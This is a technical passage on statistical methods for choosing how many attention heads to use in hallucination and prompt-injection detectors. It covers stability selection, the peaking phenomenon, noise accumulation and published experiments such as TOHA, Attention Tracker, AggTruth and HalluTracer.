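With 50 labels per half, the two lists share almost no heads, and the chosen heads are much worse than the best available. With 500, well over half of each list still differs between halves, but the chosen heads are only about 0.01 worse than the best. In the pool with 24 good heads, the ten chosen from each half are a more or less random selection of the good ones, so most of the list can change without making the chosen heads any worse.

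The designer can tell noise from interchangeable heads by testing each list on labels that weren't used to choose it. This means scoring the first half's list on the second half and vice versa, then comparing both with a random-component control, which is the same number of heads drawn at random. If both lists clearly beat random heads and do about equally well, the heads are interchangeable for practical purposes. If neither list beats random heads, the selection has added nothing.

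This test should use each full list. Testing only the heads missing from the other list would understate their performance, because they are missing precisely because they scored poorly on the examples now used to test them. A half containing 50 labels is also too small to reveal a modest advantage, since an AUROC measured on it has a standard deviation of up to about 0.08.

Mitra and colleagues found a case where even random heads did well. They tried another ranking score, based on how well each head distinguished the target task from other tasks, and took a vote among the chosen heads. The top 20 heads reached 86.75% accuracy, 20 random heads 82.5% and the worst 20 heads 81.25%. Most heads carried the information needed for the task, so an unstable list would have lowered accuracy by at most a few points. They dropped this score because it did not separate good heads from bad ones well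 enough.

Jiang and colleagues ran a comparable test on 500 held-out examples. Switching off the driving heads reduced hallucinations in all five models, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed the rate. So the driving heads matter as a group, even though about a fifth of the top 30 changes between halves.

Transfer loss can be large even when overlap is high. If hallucinated answers happen to be longer in one dataset, heads that respond to length will rank highest in both halves and do well on held-out answers from that dataset.

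### Stability selection

A designer can also use stability to choose the components. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed a method that works with almost any way of selecting variables. The designer draws a random half of the examples, ranks the components, records the top k, and repeats this many times. The designer then keeps the components that were in the top k in at least a fraction π of the repetitions. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest 100 repetitions and a π between 0.6 and 0.9. Repeating the ranking takes little compute, because the model has to process each example only once.

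Bazarova and colleagues applied this idea much more loosely when they examined which heads TOHA tends to pick. They looked at heads that appeared in at least 20% of runs, whereas each head would appear in about 1% if heads were picked at random.

The appeal of stability selection is that it limits the expected number of useless components in the final selection, E(V):

E(V) ≤ k² / ((2π − 1)p)

Suppose the designer always ranks both halves of a split. A useless head appears on both lists by chance with probability at most (k/p)², so on average at most k²/p useless heads do. This is where the numerator and p in the bound come from. A head that appears on a share π of all lists must appear on both lists in at least 2π − 1 of the splits, which is half of them when π = 0.75. Useless heads rarely appear on both lists that often, and the expected number that do is at most k²/p divided by 2π − 1.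 For k = 10 and p = 1,024, the bound is 0.2 useless heads at π = 0.75 and 0.5 at π = 0.6.

Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) refines the method by ranking both halves, and shows that the bound then holds even with a single split. With one split, the method keeps the heads that appear on both lists.

The bound assumes that all useless components are equally likely to make the list and that the ranking does no worse than random guessing. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Shah and Samworth also derived bounds that need neither assumption. These limit the number of selected components that would rarely make the list on a random half-sized sample. However, repeating the ranking on different samples does not fix a poor ranking score. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the method depends on the quality of the underlying rankings.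 If the designer ranks by Δ, for example, a useless head with a wide spread will keep making the list.

The drawback is that each ranking uses only half the labels. Suppose one head has a true AUROC of 0.75 and the other 1,023 are useless. A single ranking on 50 labels puts the real head in the top ten about four times out of five, but at least nine of the top ten are always useless. Stability selection ranks on 25 labels at a time, which puts the real head in the top ten only about 40% of the time. With π = 0.6, stability selection keeps it in roughly one selection set in four. With 100 labels, it keeps the head in about four out of five, so the designer needs twice as many labels to find the head equally often. In return, the final selection contains at most 0.5 useless heads on average. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan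 and Blanchard, 2014) extends the theory to subsamples of any size, so designers don't always have to halve their labels.

Interchangeable heads cause a different problem. In the pool with 24 equally good heads, a top-ten list has room for only ten, so even with plenty of labels each head makes the list in about 42% of repetitions on average. All the repetitions draw on the same selection set, so heads that happen to do well on it make the list more often. With π = 0.6, the method would keep about seven of the 24 and drop the other 17, which are just as good. Listing the top 30 each time would fix this by nearly always including all 24, but it would raise the bound to 1.8 useless heads at π = 0.75.

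Beinrucker and colleagues also rank random subsets of the components, which is another way to reduce competition among the good ones. If each ranking covers a random half of the pool, it includes only about 12 of the 24 good heads. On average, each good head then ranks in the top ten in about 80% of the rankings that include it.

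## How many components to keep: the trade-off in numbers

After ranking the heads, the designer has to decide how many of the top ones to keep. Keeping more adds useful heads and averages out their noise, but it also adds useless ones. A small invented pool of heads shows how these effects balance.

### A pool with twenty useful heads

Suppose 20 of 1,024 heads each carry a signal with an effect size of d = 0.5 (an AUROC of 0.64), and the other 1,004 carry none. Every head's values are normally distributed with the same spread. The designer ranks the heads by the difference between their class means, Δ, and averages the top k.

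If m of the k chosen heads are real, the sum of their values is higher on faulty examples by m × d, measured in standard deviations of a single head. If every pair of heads has a correlation of r within a class, the variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives the effect size of the detector:

D = m d / √(k(1 + (k − 1)r))

The difference between the scores of a random faulty example and a random sound example has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

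When r = 0, averaging only the 20 real heads gives D = 10/√20 = 2.24 and an AUROC of 0.94. Averaging all 1,024 heads gives D = 10/32 = 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.59, which is worse than any single real head.

In practice the designer has to use labelled examples to find the real heads. The table gives average results on fresh data when the selection set has equal numbers of faulty and sound examples.

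| Heads kept (k) | Real heads among them, 50 labels | AUROC, 50 labels | AUROC, 100 labels | AUROC, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 16.1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

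With 50 labels, a detector that uses only the top head does no better than chance in about one selection set in four. Keeping more heads makes the AUROC vary less between selection sets, even after its average has stopped rising. Its standard deviation between sets is about 0.06 at k = 10 and 0.04 at k = 50.

The column for 50 labels is nearly flat from k = 10 to k = 100 because each extra head adds signal and noise in nearly offsetting amounts. Adding one head to k uncorrelated ones increases the noise in the sum by a fraction 1/(2k). The signal has to grow by more than that fraction for the head to help, so its chance of being real must be more than half the share of real heads already on the list. At k = 20 that share is 33%, so the next head's chance must be above about 16%, and it is 17%. The AUROC peaks at about k = 25, but it changes little around the peak because each extra head adds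 almost exactly enough signal to offset its noise.

With 400 labels the ranking is nearly perfect, with about 19 real heads in the top 20, and the choice of k matters much more. Keeping only 10 heads leaves half the signal unused, while keeping 100 adds 80 heads with no signal. Even so, no choice of k can make up for too few labels. The best AUROC with 50 labels is 0.70, and 400 labels give a higher AUROC at any k from 5 to 100.

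### When the heads are correlated

Now suppose every pair of heads, including pairs with one or two useless heads, has a correlation of r = 0.3 within each class. This might happen if all the heads respond somewhat to the length of the text.

| Heads kept (k) | AUROC, perfect ranking | AUROC, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
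| 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Even with a perfect ranking, the 20 real heads now reach only 0.73 instead of 0.94. Averaging cancels the noise specific to each head but leaves the noise they share, so the detector's variance within a class never falls below 0.3 times that of a single head. An unlimited number of equally good heads would therefore reach only 0.74, and the first five already reach 0.70.

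Useless heads also do more harm when heads are correlated. They dilute the signal either way, but uncorrelated heads help average out the noise, while correlated ones cancel very little of it. With 50 labels, the best k drops from about 25 to about 4.

The ranking improves, with 8.7 real heads in the top 20 on average instead of 6.5, because the shared noise moves all the observed differences up or down together without changing their order. The detector still gets worse because its score includes the shared noise. Unlike an equal average, a trained probe could in principle subtract that noise by giving some heads negative weights.

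### When usefulness comes in degrees

The best k can be far larger in the earlier pool, where the heads' true AUROCs vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the heads are uncorrelated, the best k is 27% of the pool, or about 280 heads, regardless of the number of labels. With 50 labels, the detector's AUROC is 0.76 at k = 20 and 0.91 at k = 280.

The optimum is so large because no sharp boundary separates useful heads from useless ones. In this pool, a head's expected true effect size is a fixed fraction of its observed effect size. Adding the next head helps as long as its expected true effect size is more than half the average of those already chosen, which is the case for more than a quarter of the list.

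This result depends heavily on the assumption that the heads are uncorrelated. With r = 0.3 and 50 labels, the AUROC in the same pool peaks at only 0.63, with between 5 and 10 heads. The best k falls from about 280 to fewer than 10, even though the heads' individual quality and the number of labels stay the same. A rule that sets k from the number of labels alone can't be right for both cases.

### The peaking phenomenon

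Researchers in pattern recognition have studied this trade-off since the 1960s. They call it the peaking phenomenon because accuracy on new examples often rises to a peak and then falls as a designer adds measurements. The best-known early analysis is Hughes (1968), *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*.

Hughes considered a single measurement with a limited number of possible values. The classifier estimates from labelled examples how often each value occurs in each class, then predicts the more likely class for the value it observes. He averaged the accuracy over every possible pair of distributions for the two classes, treating all pairs as equally likely.

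As the number of values grows, the average accuracy rises steadily towards 75% if examples are unlimited, but peaks and then falls if they are finite. According to the paper's table (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977), the best number of values is 8 for 100 examples and 23 for 1,000. Beyond the peak, each value occurs too rarely for the classifier to estimate its frequency well.

These numbers count possible values, so they can't be used as the number of heads to keep. Three yes-or-no measurements have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024. Hughes's classifier has to learn a separate answer for each combination, but averaging ten heads doesn't require this. In a comment that Agrawala also reprinted, Abend and Harley accepted that peaking occurs but thought the peak lies much higher in practical problems.

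Van Campenhout raised a deeper objection to Hughes's model in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy* (1978), tracing the peak to a comparison between models that are not statistically comparable. According to the pattern-recognition site 37steps, the set of problems over which Hughes averaged changes with the number of values, whereas a designer who adds an eleventh head to a detector is still working on the same problem. The objection removes only Hughes's explanation, since peaking is real and researchers have often observed it, according to 37steps.

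Hua, Xiong and colleagues (2005) looked for the peak by simulation in *Optimal number of features as a function of sample size for various classification rules*. They tested seven kinds of classifier on up to 30 features (measurements such as a head's value) and 10 to 200 labelled examples. Every feature was useful, and the simulation added them in a fixed order, so ranking errors could not affect the results.

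For linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that weights features according to their estimated means and correlations, the best number of features depended strongly on correlation:

| Correlation between features | Best number, 30 examples | Best number, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 29 | at least 30 |
| Slight (0.125 within groups of six) | 12 | 19 |
| High (0.5 between all pairs) | 3 | 4 |

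When the features were uncorrelated, the best number to keep was about one less than the number of examples, so with 50 examples it exceeded the 30 features available. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, showed no peak up to 30 features. Hua and colleagues conclude that designers should be wary of rules of thumb taken from particular cases. *Multi factorial analysis of class prediction error* advises considering training-set size, effect size and correlation together.

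The low numbers in the bottom row are close to the best k in the correlated pool above, but partly for a different reason. Linear discriminant analysis has to estimate the features' variances and covariances, of which there are 210 for 20 features, while an equal average estimates none. If every head were equally useful, the equal average's AUROC would keep rising with k, though slowly. The peak in the tables above comes entirely from useless heads entering the list.

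Picking heads or neurons is closer to the case in which the designer has to find the useful features. *Performance of Feature Selection Methods* (Dougherty, Hua and Sima, 2009) describes simulations with 60 useful features, 1,140 useless ones and 60 labelled examples. The curve of error against the number of features kept took three shapes, depending on the classifier, the selection method and the correlations between features. With uncorrelated features ranked by a t-test (which compares class means relative to their spread) and combined by linear discriminant analysis, the error fell and then rose. In a second combination the curve sloped gently, and in a third it levelled off.

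Dougherty and colleagues recommend keeping feature sets small when examples are few, and warn that a selected set may perform poorly even though a good one exists. In a simulation with 500 features, they measured the correlation across samples between the error of five selected features and the error of the best five. It was only 0.35 with 50 examples and 0.56 with 100. On gene-expression data from 295 breast tumours, with 50 examples in each sample, it was 0.02. So if ten selected heads do badly, that is little evidence that no other ten in the model would do better.

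### Noise accumulation

In the tables above, averaging all the heads fails because most of them carry no signal. Weighting each head by its observed usefulness can also fail, even though useless heads would get small weights. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that small errors in such weights can add up until they outweigh the signal.

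They studied a classifier that multiplies each feature by its observed difference in class means, divides by its variance, and adds up the results. They proved that as the number of features p grows, the classifier's worst-case error rate approaches 50% if

√(n₁n₂ / (p(n₁ + n₂))) × Σ dⱼ²

approaches zero, where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes and dⱼ is the true effect size of feature j. The signal has to grow faster than the square root of the number of features to keep up. The proof assumes normally distributed features with the same correlations in both classes, and limits how strong those correlations can be.

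In the uncorrelated pool with 20 real heads, the squared effect sizes add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5. With 50 labels, the squared error in one head's observed effect size is 0.08 on average, for a total of 82 over all 1,024 heads. The weighted sum therefore has an effect size of about 5/√(5 + 82) = 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.65. That is better than an equal average of all heads (0.59) but worse than an equal average of the top 20 (0.70).

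More labels improve the weighted sum, which reaches about 0.82 with 400 labels and 0.94 with unlimited labels, even though it still includes every useless head. An equal average of all 1,024 heads stays at 0.59 regardless of the number of labels.

Fan and Fan tested the idea on simulated data with 30 labelled examples per class and 4,500 features, about 90 of which carried a signal. Using all the features gave an error rate of 25.2%. Ranking them by t-test and stopping at the best point reduced it to 1.3%, and ranking them by their true signal reduced it to 0.2%. So few labels were enough because some of the features had effect sizes above 1, far larger than those of the heads in this section's model.

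They also proved that, if the weakest real feature isn't too weak, the probability that the t-test separates all the real features from the useless ones approaches 1 as the sample grows. That guarantee is of little help with 50 labels and effect sizes of 0.5, where six or seven of the top 20 heads are real. Even a designer who found every real feature might do better to leave out the weakest, because they can add more noise than signal.

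To choose k, Fan and Fan derived a formula. For uncorrelated features and classes of equal size, the best k is the one that maximises

(Σ dⱼ²)² / (Σ dⱼ² + k(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂))

where both sums run over the first k features. A fuller version allows for correlation. In their simulation it chose about 30 features on average and gave an error rate of 1.5%, close to the best possible with that ranking.

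With few labels, the observed effect sizes that the designer has to put into the formula can be much too large. In the pool with 20 real heads, the top 20 on 50 labels have an average observed effect size of 0.75, but their true average is 0.16 because two thirds of them are useless. Much of the observed effect is luck, so a designer who relied on the formula would keep far too many heads.

### Features that are rare and weak

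Statisticians call useful features rare and weak when they make up a small share of the pool and each is hard to tell from noise. The 20 real heads above fit this description. Donoho and Jin developed a theory for such cases, and *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) shows at which combinations of rarity and weakness selection can succeed.

The method in the title, Higher Criticism, sets k by asking whether the top of the list contains more heads than luck would put there. For each k, the designer takes the p-value of the kth head, which is the probability that a useless head would score at least as well. Multiplying it by the size of the pool gives the number of useless heads to expect that high on the list, E. The designer then chooses the k that maximises approximately

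(k − E) / √k

usually looking only at the upper part of the list. In the model with uncorrelated heads this has a simple meaning. The difference k − E is an estimate of m, the number of real heads among the top k, and the effect size of an equal average is d × m/√k. Higher Criticism therefore picks the k at which the average appears to work best, without needing to know d or which heads are real.

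Whether this method chooses k well depends on the number of labels. With 50 labels, the statistic is typically about 1.4 at k = 20, but chance makes it vary with a standard deviation of about 1 at any given k, so the chosen k would often be far off. With 400 labels, the statistic is above 4 at k = 20, clearly more than chance would produce.

The published theory has the same limit. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) reports that Donoho and Jin showed Higher Criticism selects features for prediction better than common alternatives, especially those based on the false discovery rate (the expected share of useless features among those selected). But it adds that the real features can be identified only for some combinations of rarity and weakness, and for the rest no choice of k will recover them.

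The basic theory assumes that features are independent and that all the useful ones have equal effects. Attention heads violate these assumptions. When heads are correlated, chance can raise their scores together, so the number of high-scoring heads can look like a signal when there is none. Shuffling the labels would show how large that number gets by chance in a particular pool of heads.

### Choosing k on the labels that ranked the heads

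It may seem simpler to try several values of k and keep the one with the highest AUROC. That works if the designer measures AUROC on labels that played no part in the ranking. On the selection set itself, the result is badly misleading. For the uncorrelated pool with 20 real heads and 50 labels:

| Heads kept (k) | AUROC on the selection set | AUROC on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
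| 10 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Averaging many top-ranked heads adds up the chance effects that helped them rank highly and cancels the rest of their noise, so the AUROC on the selection set rises towards 1 whether or not the heads carry real signal. A designer using this score to choose k would pick 50 or more, or choose arbitrarily among several values with perfect scores. In the correlated pool, shared noise limits this effect, and the AUROC on the selection set peaks at about 0.81 with between 5 and 10 heads. That is a reasonable choice of k, but the peak score overstates the detector's true AUROC by more than 0.15.

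TOHA chooses k in this way but considers only values up to 10. In the uncorrelated pool, that limit prevents the worst mistakes, since any k from 5 to 10 gives nearly the same result on fresh data. The limit does not make the AUROC on the selection set any more reliable.

Reunanen (2004), in *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, found the same error in ordinary classification problems. In one experiment he used 1,000 examples with 40 features each. He built up a feature set one feature at a time, adding whichever feature most improved cross-validated accuracy. (Cross-validation trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, in rotation.) The best set by this measure had 12 features and an estimated accuracy of over 79%, compared with about 74% for all 40. On 4,000 held-out examples, the 12 features were 2.4 percentage points less accurate than all 40.

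Cross-validation gave no protection here because the search had used the cross-validation scores at every step. There is only one set of all 40 features but about 138 billion sets of 20, so a search has far more chances to find a high score by chance at intermediate sizes. Reunanen concludes that an apparent peak is often a product of the search. Some of the gain can be real, though. On the same data, a neural network kept about 10 points of an apparent gain of 16.

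Hua and colleagues warn against picking the feature-set size with the lowest estimated error. Error estimates from small samples are unreliable, especially for large feature sets, so the size picked this way may be too large.

A designer with only 50 labels may do better to fix k in advance than to use some of them to tune it. In the two pools with 20 real heads, k = 10 gives 0.69 and 0.63, compared with the best possible 0.70 and 0.65. Fixing k loses more when labels are plentiful and the heads are nearly independent. With 400 labels and r = 0, keeping 10 heads gives 0.87 instead of 0.94, but the designer then has enough labels to set some aside for choosing k.

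## What experiments found when the number of components was varied

Published experiments differ on how many components to keep. One prompt-injection detector works best with about three of 1,024 heads, while a hallucination detector does about as well with a fifth of its heads as with all of them. Comparing these results requires knowing which labels the researchers used to rank the heads, which they used to choose the number kept (k), and which they used to measure the reported AUROC.

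### Between one and ten heads

For each attention head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, but sets all distances within the prompt to zero. It then finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. The head's value is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens.

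Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to one prompt token, and the second gives 0.6 to the first answer token and no more than 0.2 to any prompt token. The shortest links have lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, so the head's value is 0.7/2 = 0.35. If the largest weights had been 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the links would have lengths of 0.8 and 0.9, and the value would be 0.85. A high value means the answer is only weakly linked to the prompt, which TOHA treats as a sign of hallucination.

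The selection has five steps:

1. Compute every head's value for every labelled answer.
2. Subtract each head's mean on sound answers from its mean on hallucinated ones, and sort the heads from the largest difference to the smallest.
3. Score the labelled answers with the first head alone and record the AUROC.
4. Add the next head, average the values, record the AUROC again, and repeat up to a cap on the number of heads.
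5. Keep the k with the highest AUROC. A larger k has to beat the best score so far, so a tie goes to the shorter list.

Using the same labels to rank the heads and set k can lead to a poor choice of k, but it does not inflate the reported AUROCs, because Bazarova and colleagues measure them on separate test answers.

In the version published at ACL 2026, Bazarova and colleagues varied the cap on the number of heads, k, from 1 to 10 and found that TOHA was already strong with a single head. With a cap of 10, the procedure can still select one or two heads, so a flat curve over the cap shows only that allowing more heads gains little. Showing that ten heads do as well as one would require a flat curve over k itself.

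If averaging really gains little, the top heads may be nearly copies of one another. Suppose averaging ten equally good heads raises the AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.76. By the averaging formula in the previous section, each pair would need a correlation of about 0.8. Alternatively, the heads further down the list may be weaker and dilute the signal from those above them. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without the AUROC of each head.

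Bazarova and colleagues also varied the size of the selection set for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They report no significant drop with 50 labels and mostly stable results as the set grows. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the best of 1,024 useless heads scores about 0.77 on 50 labels, if the good heads are good enough. With 50 labels, a head with a true AUROC of 0.89 would outrank all the useless ones in nearly every selection set, at least in a ranking by AUROC, but a head with a true AUROC of 0.61 would typically have about 90 useless heads above it.

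Both cases may occur in TOHA's results. An earlier version of the paper, which used 150 labels and at most six heads, gives these AUROCs for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs:

| Test data | TOHA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| MS MARCO (questions answered from web pages) | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
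| News summaries from RAGTruth | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |

On CoQA, 50 labels could well be enough to find strong heads. If detection performance on XSum stayed flat from 50 labels upwards, the result would be hard to interpret, because the selection might be equally poor at every number of labels.

The size of the test sets alone could produce most of the spread over the five runs, so the spread may not show how much the choice of heads matters. For Mistral-7B on XSum, the test set is a quarter of the data, or about 75 hallucinated and 112 sound answers. At that size, an AUROC near 0.61 has a standard deviation of about 0.04 even if the detector never changes, and the reported spread is 0.03. For CoQA, with about 194 answers of each kind, the standard deviation is about 0.02, and the reported spread is also 0.02. Five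 runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

The spreads still help somewhat in comparing methods. TOHA's lead of 0.09 on MS MARCO is more than twice the larger spread, whereas on the RAGTruth summaries, where it tied, there could still be a small difference in either direction. The spreads do not show whether the five runs chose the same heads or the same k. Comparing k = 1 with k = 10 within each run would be far more precise than comparing two averages, because both detectors would be tested on the same answers.

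The TOHA paper's main comparison is with LLM-Check, a 2024 method that differs from TOHA in both the attention statistic it uses and the heads it includes. LLM-Check averages its statistic over all the heads of one fixed layer, and its AUROCs on Mistral-7B run from 0.50 to 0.62. Bazarova and colleagues take TOHA's lead as showing that heads do not contribute equally, but the comparison does not separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of changing the statistic. A random-component control would do so by averaging TOHA's own statistic over heads drawn at random.

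### From every head down to one

Attention Tracker keeps every head that passes the margin test described earlier, rather than a fixed number k, so a larger margin m leaves fewer heads. Hung and colleagues varied m for Llama3-8B. They chose heads using their 30 normal and 30 attacked sentences, then measured AUROC on a public collection of prompt injections from the company deepset. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages and a total of 1,024 heads.

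| Margin m | Share of heads kept | Number of heads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 83.5% | 855 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 438 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 10.4% | about 106 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 2.1% | about 22 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.3% | about 3 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.869 |

The curve peaks, as the averaging model predicts. Removing the weaker half of the pool changes almost nothing. Performance improves greatly between 438 heads and 22, shows no visible difference between 22 and 3, and falls by more than 0.1 in the last step down to a single head.

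The AUROC falls from 0.985 with the top 22 heads to 0.82 with the average of all 1,024. If the other 1,002 heads added only uncorrelated noise of the same size, it would fall to about 0.62. Either many of those heads also react to attacks, or their values are so small that they barely affect the average.

The first row of the margin test supports the view that many heads react. At m = 0, a head passes if its mean attention to the instruction is higher for normal sentences than for attacked ones. Useless heads would pass about half the time, but 83.5% of the heads passed. Length may explain some of this, because the attacked sentences are longer and a head's weights add up to 1, so extra text leaves less attention for the instruction. Hung and colleagues found that, in the heads they had selected, attention to the instruction falls only slightly as the text grows. The effect could be larger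 in the heads they left out.

The drop in accuracy at m = 5 shows that relying only on the top-ranked head can make a detector worse on new data. The one head that remains has an effect size above 10 on the selection sentences, assuming its spread is similar in both classes, but it is much less accurate on the deepset data than the group of three. It may respond mainly to the wording of the command in the selection sentences. Averaging three heads makes the detector less dependent on any one of them. This result comes from a single head in a single model, so another model might show no such drop.

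The labels used to rank the heads were not used to measure these AUROCs. However, m = 4 is the default and has the highest AUROC in the table, and the deepset data is also one of the two benchmarks on which Hung and colleagues compare their detector with others. If they chose the default from this table, the detector's score on that benchmark is too high, but only by a tiny amount, since m = 3 scores only 0.001 lower.

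### Trained probes on hundreds of heads

Experiments with Lookback Lens, a hallucination detector that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, had a different result. For each head, the detector computes the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the newly written text, and it feeds these shares to a trained probe. Chuang and colleagues tried 10, 50 and 100 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads (about 1%, 5% and 10%), as well as all of them. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) report in *AggTruth* that accuracy rose with the number of heads and was highest with all 1,024.

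Matys and colleagues pointed out that this left a wide gap between 10% and 100%, and that the test used answers already cut into labelled spans, which a detector doesn't have while a model is still writing. They examined the gap with a similar detector in four models. Their method uses only attention to the supplied passage. One version adds up each head's attention to the passage, and another measures how far a head's attention pattern is from the average in its layer. The detector averages each head's value over a window of eight tokens and feeds the averages to a logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

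The number of labels is much larger than in TOHA or Attention Tracker. The researchers trained on answers to 1,535 questions from Natural Questions in one arrangement, and on summaries of 1,000 articles from CNN/Daily Mail in the other. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated tokens. Each eight-token window starts one token after the previous one, so an answer of 60 tokens yields 53 labelled windows. But neighbouring windows share seven tokens, so 53 windows carry far less information than 53 separate answers would.

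Matys and colleagues then tried several ways of choosing heads. One keeps the heads whose values correlate most strongly with the label, and another uses the L1 penalty. A third adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains the probe, and keeps the heads whose weights are larger than the random column's. The next table compares all the heads with a smaller selection they list for each case. Each figure is the average AUROC over three test sets, one from the same task as the training data and two from the other task.

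| Model | Training task | Share of heads in the smaller selection | AUROC, all heads | AUROC, smaller selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions | 19.9% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 45.6% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions | 19.2% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 43.2% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions | 19.9% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries | 31.3% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
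| Gemma-2-9B | Questions | 19.9% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Summaries | 10.0% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Averaged over all eight cases, the probe scored 0.695 when it used between a tenth and a half of the heads and 0.692 when it used all of them, a difference too small to matter in practice.

Results on single test sets changed more than the averages did. For Gemma-2-9B trained on summaries, cutting the pool of 672 heads to a tenth lowered the AUROC on other summaries from 0.662 to 0.617 but raised it on the two sets of questions, from 0.697 to 0.749 and from 0.572 to 0.625. The full pool did better on the test set from the training task in six of the eight cases. On test sets from the other task, the smaller selection did better in nine of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give.

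Matys and colleagues conclude that leaving out some heads can improve performance, and that the best results came from keeping at least about half. The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it looks, because the test labels helped to set the number of heads. They rated each selection method by how far it fell short of the best known AUROC on the three test sets, then showed the method with the best rating. Even with this advantage, the best method beat the full pool by more than one percentage point in only three of the eight cases, and in one case no method beat it. In five cases the best method kept more than three quarters of the heads.

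Heads can pass the random-column test too easily. The test compares each head with three random columns in turn. A head whose weight behaved like a random column's would beat at least two of the three half the time, but in Llama-3.1-8B, 96.8% of the heads did so. Many of them may have passed because they resemble other heads rather than because they detect hallucinations. Matys and colleagues found that the heads' values were strongly correlated with one another. When a probe's inputs are nearly identical, it can give one a large positive weight and another a large negative weight with little effect on the result. A column of fresh random numbers has no near-copy to offset it, so its weight tends to stay small.

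The heads' values suggest the same overlap. In most of the datasets and models, heads tended to have higher values on sound text than on hallucinated text, and in some datasets almost all of them did. Yet a version of the random-column test that accepts only positive weights kept 43% to 48% of the heads in the selections listed. So heads whose values shift in the same direction get weights of both signs, as one would expect if the probe partly subtracts them from one another to cancel what they share.

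### One head from every layer

Another way to fix k is to take one component from each layer. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a statement is false, or whether a model is about to answer wrongly, before the model writes anything. It trains a probe on every head and keeps the head with the highest AUROC in each layer. The detector's score is the average output of the selected probes, one per layer, so a model with 32 layers has k = 32 and k doesn't need tuning.

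The researchers rank the probes on the same examples used to train them, which can favour overfitted probes, although they penalise large weights to reduce this risk. They also repeat the whole selection on bootstrap samples of the training data and average the results. The selected head may differ between samples, so one layer's score can combine several heads.

Choosing heads within each layer also narrows the search. The best of 1,024 useless heads is expected to score 3.25 standard deviations above chance, but the best of 32 only 2.07. For heads that produce a single number, these correspond to AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.67 on 50 labelled examples. However, this method selects heads from every layer, including layers where no head is any good.

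Guo and colleagues compared different sets of layers in six models on three collections of true and false statements, giving 18 combinations of model and collection, with five-fold cross-validation. Averaging over all the layers predicted truth better than using the single layer that looked best on the training data. They weighted the layers equally in every test, so the gain came from using more layers rather than from a better way of combining them.

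### Why the best number differs

The results differ most clearly by how the detector combines its heads. In Attention Tracker, which averages them equally, using the whole pool lowered AUROC by more than 0.16. In Lookback Lens and AggTruth, a trained probe could shrink or cancel the contributions of unhelpful heads, and using the whole pool gave the best result or close to it. HalluTracer also averages, but over probes that were each trained on the labels, and it includes only the best probe from each layer.

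TOHA's own statistic shows both patterns. In addition to the average of a few heads, Bazarova and colleagues trained a classifier on the values of all the heads:

| Model and test data | TOHA, at most six heads | Classifier on all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.88 | 0.96 |

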